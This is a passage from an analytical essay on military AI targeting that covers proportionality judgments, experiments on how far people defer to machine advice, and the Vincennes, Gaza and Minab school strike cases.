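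The figures need some caution. The medians for the headquarters come from only 66 academics and 99 officers, according to *Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019). The descriptions were also short, so one reader may have imagined that destroying the headquarters would end the war, and another that the enemy would replace it within days. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about the military advantage rather than the meaning of "excessive". Combat experience made no real difference to the officers' answers, but the American officers accepted more civilian deaths than the Israelis.

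Lawyers disagree too, partly along political lines. In an experiment summarised in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy*, 331 practising lawyers and legal academics judged a plan for a targeted killing. The researchers varied the importance of the goal and the severity of the harm, and the lawyers responded to both, as they should. But hawks had a 91% probability of judging a given plan proportionate, compared with 78% for centrists and 52% for doves, even with the most extreme respondents on each side excluded. The sample was not specifically military lawyers, who might agree more after training together.

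One result in *Unreliable Protection* counts somewhat against Dorsey. The study first showed some participants a figure of 30 civilian deaths to test whether an irrelevant number would shift their answers towards it. The academics were as prone to biases of this kind as the public, while the officers showed no significant bias. But a figure in a questionnaire carries less weight than a cut-off that headquarters has issued and colleagues apply every day.

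Software could make the answers more uniform by treating two similar strikes alike, however hawkish the person on duty was, and that would be fairer. But its designers would have to choose which answer it should apply, and for the headquarters a quarter of the academics named 50 deaths or fewer while another quarter named 500 or more. The median was 125, but using it as the limit would not make it correct, and the limit would differ depending on whether the designers had asked Americans or Israelis.

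Amichai Cohen, an Israeli law professor, argues in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* that experts cannot agree on a number. He would instead apply the principle of proportionality through the process before an attack and the investigation afterwards. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the experiment, turns to virtue ethics, which asks how a person of good character would act. Cohen's proposal is easier to check, and better estimates would help it. If a force records its forecasts and then counts the dead, it may find that it underestimates casualties in apartment blocks, for example, and can correct the model. Such corrections could save lives even without agreement on what "excessive" means. Defense Daily reported a similar argument for recalibrating the American method.

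### What the approver may take from the estimate

An approver can usually trust a comparison between two weapons more than the estimate for either one. Suppose the estimate is 12 deaths for a large bomb and 4 for a small one at the same hour. If the building holds twice as many people as assumed, the true figures are 24 and 8, and the small bomb still kills a third as many. If the small bomb would achieve the military objective, the duty to take precautions already requires the approver to choose it. It also requires waiting until the building is emptier, where that is feasible. An attack with proportionate harm can still be unlawful because the attacker could have avoided some of that harm.

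For the 8 remaining deaths, the approver has to find out whether the figure describes the people who are there now and how much worse the outcome could be. The approver then has to decide what the attack would gain today and whether that gain justifies killing those people. It helps to write down the reason without mentioning the cut-off or the score. A lawyer or a superior can challenge a reason such as "The launcher in the courtyard will fire on the town tonight, and we have no other way to stop it", but not "Estimate 8, limit 10", which would read the same even if the target had no military value.

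## Do people defer to machine advice too much or too little?

People defer too much in some cases and too little in others. In one set of experiments on the use of force, participants changed most of the answers that a robot disputed at random. Participants in another set paid almost no attention to computer labels, most likely because they could check the advice with their own eyes and the first group could not.

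Researchers usually measure deference by asking a person for an answer, showing them advice, and letting them answer again. Someone who switches from a right answer to a wrong one makes an error of commission. Automation bias can also cause errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, but hardly any of the experiments below could detect these.

### Cadets and the public

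*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all 25 or younger with some university education. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with only 7 or 10 seconds to decide and part of the aircraft hidden.

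In most rounds, participants then read a recommendation from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The text described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so the "extensively tested" algorithm and the one still in testing were each wrong about half the time.

Cadets changed 6.5% of their answers and the public 11.6%. If the two groups behaved alike, a gap that large would occur less than once in a thousand such studies. The study's summary tables list higher rates, 14% and 23%, without an explanation, but the ratio is similar. Cadets switched about as often for the algorithm (6.5%) as for the human analyst (6.1%), but nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser (8.5%) as for one still in testing (4.6%). That was a sensible response to what they had read, although the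 description did not include how often the advice was right.

Kahn and colleagues measured how often the algorithm misled people in the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to settle the answer. Cadets followed the algorithm to a wrong answer in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%), a difference that was also significant at the 0.001 level. The advice was right in about half of these rounds, so when it was wrong, people followed it at roughly twice these rates. A regression limited to wrong advice, and adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and views of AI, estimated the rate at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

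The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and concludes that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is doubtful because it appears to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, read correct advice and kept the answer would then count as having rejected the advice. The study counts 516 rounds, which is close to the total expected with algorithmic advice (about 524, if 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an algorithm). Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may also keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the algorithm.

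The finding that cadets followed bad advice less often than the public is better supported, but the reason for it is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain it. Cadets did know more about AI, yet in the regression neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice. Cadets were also much better at the task from the start, getting 77% of practice answers right against 52% for the public. With only two possible answers, the public did barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick with their answer. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The groups also took the survey at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar.

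The experiment also shows little about how the cadets would behave in a war. They answered a 12-minute survey for a small amount of course credit, and nobody would die if they were wrong. They worked alone, whereas headquarters staff follow procedures. Kahn and colleagues point out that staff can cause harm by following procedures that rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, even if no individual is biased.

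### Does knowing about AI help?

The public sample came from an earlier experiment with the same task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. They combined scores for each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into a single index. People at the bottom of the index switched answers on an algorithm's advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people in the middle and 16% for people at the top.

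Horowitz and Kahn compare this curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On this account, novices distrust AI, people with some experience trust it too much, and experts know when to check it. The explanation is plausible, but switching doesn't always show bias, because the advice was right half the time and some of the people who switched were correcting their own mistakes. The sample also included few experts, since only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

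People also switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds had both shorter deadlines and better-hidden aircraft, so the experiment cannot show how much of the increase came from time pressure.

### Random advice about whether to kill

The most alarming results come from Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. After a reminder that mistakes could kill children, participants played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile.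 The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but participants didn't know that it was agreeing and disagreeing at random.

In the first experiment, 135 people at a university reversed 58.3% of the answers that the robot disputed. In the second, 423 people online reversed 67.3%. These are shares of disputed answers, not of participants. In the first experiment, accuracy fell from 72.1% for first answers to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. In the second, it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy can fall this far because a robot that disagrees at random will mostly dispute right answers if most first answers are right.

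Random agreement also did harm that is easier to overlook. When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, even though they had learned nothing. In a real headquarters, an officer who has misidentified a target might stop looking for further evidence once the software agrees.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and judged by results it was, because the advice was worthless. But the participants had little chance of finding that out. Nobody told them which answers had been right, and on average they rated their confidence in their first answers at only about 55 out of 100. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with a typical participant in the first experiment about four times in 12, compared with about six times for the random robot. Few people would notice that difference while trying to remember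 the images. The experiment does show that people who are unsure will readily accept a machine's competence without evidence of it. People who stood by a disputed answer had started out more confident in it than people who gave way.

The robot's appearance made little difference. People reversed 67.9% of disputed answers when the adviser was a talking humanoid on a screen, and 65.1% when it was a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box. The experiments had no human adviser, so they can't show whether people would have deferred as often to an equally confident stranger.

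### When the person can see the target

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found almost no deference in a task where participants could watch the target themselves (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). In 2024 they had 81 Australian officer cadets play a gunner covering a patrol with a remote-controlled weapon. Each cadet watched 12 clips, each about 20 seconds long, of a stranger approaching or walking past, and could click the mouse to shoot. Their orders allowed them to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those that object-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong.

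Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to whether cadets decided correctly, but what the stranger was carrying often did. In one series of clips, cadets made far more mistakes when the person held a camera than when the person held a rifle, meaning they shot people they should have spared. Correct labels didn't measurably reduce those mistakes. If labels reliably distinguish cameras from rifles, ignoring them can also lead to civilian deaths.

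With 81 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect. Dobos and colleagues also suspect that the cadets discounted the labels because the instructions warned that labels could be wrong. That may have contributed, but Holbrook's robot gave a similar warning about itself, and participants still changed most of the answers it disputed. The larger difference between the studies is that the cadets could look at the person's hands, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol.

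### Israeli military personnel

The largest experimental study with military participants suggests that people rely on machine advice too little. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky rebuilt the interface of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments. The abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports a total of 2,015 Israeli military participants and "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

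Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that study participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The gap disappeared when participants got more detailed information. He found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. He also objects, with some justification, that legal scholars often assume, without citing evidence, that people will rubber-stamp a machine's targets.

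Soldiers who prefer intelligence from people may still approve too many of the strikes that software proposes. Suppose that only half of all proposed strikes deserve approval, and soldiers approve 80% of those proposed by an officer and 70% of those proposed by software. They trust the software less but still approve too many of its strikes. Hesitating over a machine's proposal is also not necessarily a mistake when many civilians would die. If the alternative is to hold fire, refusing may be right whatever the source of the intelligence.

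The result also seems to conflict with *+972 Magazine*'s report that Israeli officers approved Lavender's targets in about 20 seconds each, but both could be true. A soldier who judges a few strikes in a study has time to be suspicious and knows that researchers are watching. An officer with hundreds of names left to review may approve them quickly without trusting the software much.

### What explains the difference

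| Experiment | Participants | Could they check the advice? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 people at a university, 423 online | No | They reversed 58% and 67% of disputed answers |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 young adults | Yes, in the easier rounds | They followed about 8% (cadets) and 18% (public) of wrong advice |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 cadets | Yes, by watching the person | Labels made no measurable difference |
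| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 military personnel | Better when they got more detail | They approved fewer strikes on machine intelligence, until they got more detail |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable because Holbrook's cover only answers that the robot disputed, while Kahn's appear to include rounds in which the wrong advice matched the participant's own mistake. Even so, people deferred most when they had the least information to judge by. Likewise, less confident participants deferred more often within Holbrook's experiments, and people switched more in harder rounds in Horowitz and Kahn's.

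If that explanation is right, the danger is greatest in the kind of targeting where armies get the most help from software. A gunner who can see a rifle can check a label against what they see, but an officer reviewing a man's risk score, calculated by software from thousands of phone records, is closer to the position of Holbrook's participants.

There is less evidence that people defer to machines because they are machines. The West Point cadets treated human and algorithmic advice almost alike, and the Israeli participants preferred the human source. People can also die when operators trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their system's correct identification of it.

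Studies of attitudes help less with this question, because a soldier's stated willingness to work with a system doesn't show whether they would catch its mistakes. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, for example, describes an experiment that varied nine attributes of military AI, including its use and oversight, and measured how willing US service members were to work with it.

### Why a better system's errors are harder to catch

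Users have less reason to check a more accurate system. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* makes the related point that systems that reduce mental effort also encourage people to hand over their judgment.

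An officer who reviews 50 files a day should come across about five errors a day if the software is wrong in 10% of them, which is good reason to stay alert. If the software is wrong in 1%, there is about one error every two days, and 99 reviews out of 100 only confirm what the screen showed. The officer comes to see checking as a waste of time. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, since AI mistakes often look plausible.

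This doesn't mean that the less accurate system is safer. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong and *c* is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, then

share of all outputs that are wrong and get through = *e*(1 − *c*)

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs from software that is wrong 10% of the time. If the reviewer catches 60% of the errors, 40 get through. If the software is wrong only 1% of the time and the reviewer becomes complacent and catches just 20%, 8 get through, and even a reviewer who caught none would let through only 10.

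The reviewer's trust in the better software becomes a problem when conditions change. If the force moves to a city where that software is wrong 10% of the time, and the reviewer still catches only 20% of its errors, 80 errors get through in every 1,000 recommendations, twice as many as with the worse software and an alert reviewer. The software's good record has made the reviewer less careful when care is most needed, and the screen may look the same as before.

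Short experiments are bad at detecting complacency. If advice is wrong 1% of the time, a participant who does 12 rounds has an 11% chance of seeing at least one error. Kahn's and Holbrook's teams avoided this problem by making errors common, but their participants therefore never had the chance to become complacent. A realistic test would need hundreds of dull, correct recommendations before the first bad one.

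The cadet, robot and video experiments used scripted messages or labels, whereas a language model can answer an officer's objections and give reasons for a strike. Holbrook's talking robots were slightly more persuasive than the one that used a text box. This suggests that conversation could increase deference, but an experiment with scripted replies can't measure by how much.

### What the public will accept

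The public seems to care whether a person makes the final decision. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in the United States, Britain, China, Taiwan and five European Union countries. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from satellite image analysis to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

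In every country, people favoured the non-lethal uses over the lethal ones and liked the fully autonomous lethal system least. Support for the lethal uses fell as the human role shrank. Still, only the United Kingdom's average rating for the autonomous system was below the middle of the seven-point scale. People who saw AI as beneficial to society were the most supportive of its military uses, followed by those with hawkish views on foreign policy. Moral objections to letting machines decide over life and death predicted opposition to the autonomous system, but not to military AI in general.

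Respondents rated AI that suggests attack options more favourably than AI that attacks on its own. The question about suggestions didn't say how closely anyone would examine them, so the answers don't show whether respondents would accept a system in which a human approves every suggestion.

### Accurate advice to do something wrong

Almost all of these experiments test whether people notice when a machine gets a fact wrong, such as whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, or whether an image showed an enemy or a civilian symbol. A participant who always found out the truth would get a perfect score, but an officer who did so could still follow a recommendation for a strike that would kill far too many civilians for what it would gain.

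Two of the studies come close to testing this. The Australian cadets had to judge hostile intent, and their briefing said that civilians in the area carried weapons, so recognising a rifle wasn't always enough. But the labels only named what was on the screen and included no recommendation to shoot. The Israeli experiments varied the collateral damage, as such a test should, but they mainly compared human and machine sources. They show that people were warier of the machine when more civilians would die, but not whether people refused unlawful strikes.

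Some evidence suggests that machines can influence moral choices as well as factual ones. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, cites earlier laboratory research in which people who worked with an industrial robot became more willing to break a moral rule for the greater good. It also notes that most such studies used brief encounters and all-or-nothing dilemmas about sacrificing someone. An officer usually has other options, such as waiting, using a smaller weapon or asking for another drone pass.

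A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether a machine's recommendation changes officers' moral judgment. Researchers could describe a strike on two lookouts that would kill nine civilians, assure officers that every fact was correct, and ask whether they approve. One group would see only this description. A second would also see a machine's recommendation to strike, with a high score and a note that the estimated civilian deaths were below the cut-off of ten. If more officers approved in the second group, the recommendation would have changed their moral judgment without correcting any facts. A third group could see the same recommendation from a human colleague, to show whether officers respond differently to machine and human advice.

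## What has happened when armed forces acted on machine recommendations?

Three cases often come up in arguments about machine advice and force. In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner. From 2023 Israel reportedly relied on software to choose people and buildings to bomb in Gaza. On 28 February 2026 a missile, almost certainly American, hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of a war that US forces planned with the Maven Smart System. If the first reports about Gaza are right, it is the only one of the three that is a clear example of people obeying bad machine advice, but Israel denies those reports.

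### The USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the plane, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides the ship's missiles. The US Navy's official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared what the crew remembered with what Aegis had recorded. In the recordings, the aircraft climbed steadily from take-off along a commercial air route, and its transponder, which answers radar signals with an identifying code, sent a civilian code. The crew believed the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter. One operator reported a military code, and others called out that the aircraft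 was descending towards the ship and speeding up. It hadn't answered the ship's radio warnings, but the ship had sent most of them on a military frequency that airliners don't monitor.

Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed. He thought stress and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part, because the crew expected an attack and interpreted what they saw to match. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, notes that later investigations, including one by *Newsweek*, also blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

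Kahn and colleagues therefore cite the case as one in which people wrongly rejected a machine. That is fair as far as the data go, but Aegis did not identify the aircraft as an airliner or recommend holding fire. It supplied heights, speeds and codes, which people had to interpret. The large screens in front of the captain did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so an operator had to compare successive numbers on a small display. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended looking into a better display. Some of the crew may never have taken in the correct numbers, in which case they did not knowingly overrule the machine.

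The writer P. W. Singer draws the opposite lesson from the same seven-minute encounter. He says the crew trusted the computer too much, because their screens showed the aircraft as an assumed enemy and nobody challenged the label. The screens showed the wrong label but the correct numbers, so the case can support either lesson. It better supports a narrower claim, that correct data on a screen won't protect anyone if a frightened crew can't read it at a glance.

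### Gaza from 2023

Israel's two best-known targeting systems reportedly propose different kinds of target. The Gospel proposes buildings and other structures, while Lavender flags individual people.

In November 2023 the Israeli military announced that its Gospel system helped it produce targets at a fast pace. It said the software extracts recent intelligence and gives a recommendation to a human analyst, with the goal of a complete match between the recommendation and the analyst's own identification. Aviv Kochavi, the military's former chief of staff, said that a machine produced 100 targets a day during the fighting in 2021, up from about 50 a year in Gaza previously. A complete match would be a good sign if analysts identified targets before seeing the recommendations, but analysts who saw the recommendations first could achieve it by always agreeing.

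The allegations about Lavender come mainly from Yuval Abraham's article in *+972 Magazine*, which rests on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to them, the system at one point marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% had ties to Hamas, and the army then approved sweeping use of the list. After that approval, officers reviewed individual names for 20 seconds each. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) summarises the allegation as operators treating the software's recommendations like human decisions.

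If that 90% held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no ties to Hamas. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of people killed. But the figure may understate the errors that matter in law. The sample was reportedly checked for ties to Hamas, which governed Gaza, so civil servants may have been counted as correct hits. Even if the officers were right about the 90%, their account is damaging, because an approver who knows that one name in ten is wrong has a specific reason to look further.

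The Israeli military said it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues point to later reporting that disputes the first accounts.

The accounts may differ partly because they cover different periods. Abraham's sources mainly described the first weeks of the war, when they say the pressure to find targets was greatest. Officers who served later, or in another unit, could truthfully describe a slower process. Calling the system a database does little to settle the dispute, since a database can rank people by score and an officer can treat the top of the list as approved targets. The army would have records of how long each file stayed open and how often officers rejected a name, but it has published neither.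 The 20-second figure therefore remains an allegation by anonymous officers, as does their account of how many expected civilian deaths commanders accepted.

### Maven in the war on Iran

The American use of AI in Iran is far less disputed, because officials have boasted about it. The United States and Israel began bombing on 28 February 2026, and the US called its part Operation Epic Fury. In March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, described Maven's work to a Palantir conference. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven merged radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture, matched weapons to targets and drew up courses of action. After an attack, the software could also go through damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes.

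Accounts differ on what the language models inside Maven did. Klare writes that commanders could use Anthropic's Claude, combined with Maven, to list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, also report that Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, used Claude through Maven. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a narrower use, in which Claude scanned and summarised documents. But a summary that omits a reference to a school could do as much damage as a bad ranking.

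Just Security reports that the US selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as it could process before Maven. O'Connor writes that the US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in that time. In June the Pentagon's AI chief said in a sworn court declaration that xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven workflows used to send over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

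These totals don't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people worked in parallel and much of the work was years old. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, say a fixed site such as a naval base would have come from a list the US had compiled over decades, which military lawyers scrutinise. Human reviewers would have looked over the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

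By September 2026, Maven had also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to the official quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Having one screen saves officers the time of reconciling several systems and can bring scattered warnings together. But it also gives them fewer chances to see two systems disagree, and it makes everyone depend on whatever database feeds the screen.

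### The school in Minab

US officials cited in Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) said American and Israeli strikes began at 9.45 that morning, local time. The provincial governor said the Shajareh Tayyebeh school was hit at 10.45. Accounts from witnesses and Iranian media collected by Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war, put the strike later, between about 11.16 and 11.20. Teachers had already announced that the school was closing and were phoning parents to ask them to collect their children when at least two missiles hit the school and a neighbouring pharmacy.

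Counts of the dead vary. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) still cited that figure in July, although in April the Minab prosecutor had lowered an earlier total of 168 to 156. He counted 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Of the pupils, 73 were boys, although news reports often call the school a girls' school. Airwars has identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13.

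The US has not formally accepted responsibility. When reporters asked President Trump about evidence that the missile was a Tomahawk, he said another country could have fired it (TIME, 2026). By June the government had conceded only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Pentagon has also said the school was inside an active military base. A Minab resident told PBS that this was a lie. But in March, officials speaking anonymously told several news organisations that a preliminary military inquiry had found the US at fault. They told the Washington Post (2026) that the likely cause was an intelligence error on the target list.

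The American database still treated the school's site as military, an error that was years old. Satellite images from 2013 show the school building inside the Guard's compound, but by 2016 a wall separated the two and the school had its own entrance. Air Force Times, citing a Reuters investigation, notes that the school was less than 100 yards from the base but had a website and was active on social media, so anyone who searched for it online could have found it. The error could also have misled any lawyer who relied on the database and distorted any estimate of civilian harm based on it.

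The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note that one of its targets was a school. According to The New Arab, a source told CNN that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site but that its findings never reached the database. Both reports may describe the same finding. In either case, the US government had the correct information, but the people who approved the target were apparently using a record that did not contain it.

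Three sources told CNN that the platform staff use to develop targets had built-in alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". The sources said this contributed directly to the strike. If they are right, officials overrode good advice from part of the software.

### Human failure, or a process too fast for checks?

Nobody has publicly established that an AI error caused the strike. Image-recognition software might have mislabelled the building, and Maven's early record gives some reason to consider this possibility. In early tests, according to Just Security, it identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. A language model might also have left the school out of a summary, or ranked the site highly without indicating that the entry was old.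 More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had picked out the school. No public evidence supports or rules out any of these possibilities.

Albergotti's sources blame human analysts, who they say failed to notice changes in satellite images and either missed public information about the school or never added it to the database. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since software can compare old and new images pixel by pixel and search the internet for every address on a list. In March, officials told the *New York Times* that it was human error and unlikely to be the result of new technology. Lawfare also attributes the problem to a deeply flawed process for choosing targets, whether or not that process included AI.

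Others put more weight on speed. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told *Newsweek* that the military mainly uses these systems to generate as many potential targets as possible, which leaves reviewers very little time. Klare's description of Central Command's preliminary assessment complicates the first account, because it says the site went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. That can be true even if people made the original mistake. Software that ranks entries from an old database will carry its errors into a new list, which may look more current than the data it contains.

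Striking faster can make an old error deadly even if the software works correctly. Suppose one entry in 200 on an old target list has become a civilian site, and staff can properly recheck 100 entries a day, enough to cover the 100 targets the force strikes daily. If new software lets the force strike 1,000 a day and the staff stays the same size, 900 go unchecked, and four or five of those will probably be civilian sites. These numbers are invented, but this explanation fits the published facts better than a rogue algorithm or one careless analyst. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told *Newsweek* that such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up such errors.

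The US could probably have done more checking before the strikes. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which 21 people on 12-hour shifts could finish in two days. Some checks would take longer or need new satellite images, and The New Arab reports that analysts were unable to update everything before the strikes began. But the US chose the date of its attack, and the naval base could not move. Planners could also have held back only the targets with an alert and struck the rest. A commander might answer that a surprise attack works best all at once, before the enemy can disperse or shoot back. That is a serious argument for hitting missile launchers in the first hour, but a much weaker one for hitting a building that had stood on the edge of a compound for over a decade.

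How badly the officials behaved in ignoring the alerts depends on how many other targets carried the same warning, a figure nobody has released. If only a few dozen did, ignoring the alerts was reckless. If most of the list did, staff had probably learned to click past the warning, and the fault lies more with those who let the database deteriorate and then used it to plan such a large attack.

Some targeting experts hope that more automation will prevent a repeat, for instance by checking every target against services such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a person. Such a check would be easy to run and would probably have flagged the school. But if CNN's sources are right, people ignored an automatic warning, so a second warning would help only if it stopped the strike until somebody had dealt with it. Staff must also be available to do that. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Defense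 Secretary Pete Hegseth had dramatically scaled back the Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent the accidental targeting of civilians.

### An investigation without a report

A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. One of CNN's sources said officials knew within days how the mistake had happened. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, and its findings reached Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. An official said the later delay was because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. On 19 May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, told lawmakers that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026).

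In July CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review, and in October Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to hold the findings back until after the midterm elections on 3 November. On 26 November O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released them, and that media reports pointed to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The outdated intelligence has been linked to a database entry and the ignored warnings to a set of alerts. No specific mechanism has so far been named for the over-reliance on AI, and the phrase may only mean that people trusted a list because a modern system displayed it.

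The comparison with 1988 is uncomfortable because the Navy published a version of Fogarty's report that August, less than two months after the airliner went down. Aegis had recorded what it displayed, so outsiders could compare the crew's memories with the data and see that they conflicted. Maven presumably keeps similar records, which could show whether the school's entry carried an alert, who dismissed it, how long they looked at the file and whether a model had ranked or summarised it. Some of that would reveal how the US finds targets, which an army at war has good reason to protect, but the age of one database entry and the time an officer spent on it would reveal very little about those methods.

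On the *Vincennes*, and apparently at Minab, correct information was available but did not change the decision. If *+972*'s sources are right, the same was true in Gaza, where the army knew roughly how often its list was wrong. In all three cases, someone with the time and authority to act on the information already on a screen, in a note or from a sample could have prevented the deaths in question without a better algorithm.

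But that pattern comes from three disasters, which are a poor sample because when an officer rejects a bad nomination, nobody dies and reporters don't hear about it. Neither Israel nor the United States has published how many machine nominations its officers rejected, or how often the strikes they approved hit the wrong target. Lewis argues that a force that doesn't assess the effects of its operations can't tell whether its tools make matters better or worse. The US struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Outsiders know even less than the military does, and can't tell whether the school was the only target with a record ten years out of date, or whether there were many others and most of those buildings happened to be empty.

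## Is there a duty to follow a machine that is more often right?

A force whose software identifies targets better than its people do probably has a duty to consult it, and an officer should normally hold fire when it labels someone a civilian. But the software's better record doesn't by itself oblige anyone to strike the people it labels as fighters.

The argument for following the machine is that fewer people would die by mistake. Suppose a force has to sort 1,000 men, half of them fighters and half civilians. Its officers classify 70% of each group correctly, and its software 90%. If the force attacks everyone its officers identify as a fighter, it attacks 150 civilians. If it relies on the software instead, it attacks 50. A commander who insists on human judgment therefore attacks 100 more civilians and lets 100 more fighters escape, which would be hard to justify to the civilians' families.

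The international lawyer Heller (2023) argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that people in combat are tired, frightened and biased, and that training does little to change that. Once autonomous weapons comply with the law of armed conflict better than soldiers do, he thinks using them will be legally required. Even Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who opposes such weapons, accepts that fewer civilian deaths would make a strong case for them. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) draws on the philosopher Bradley Strawser's principle that it is wrong to order soldiers to run unnecessary lethal risks. Civilians have at least as good a claim to be spared such risks.

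Heller is also sceptical of human review, because a person supervising a machine has the usual biases and may stop paying attention. He would rather have people test and certify the system before the battle, when they have time to think.

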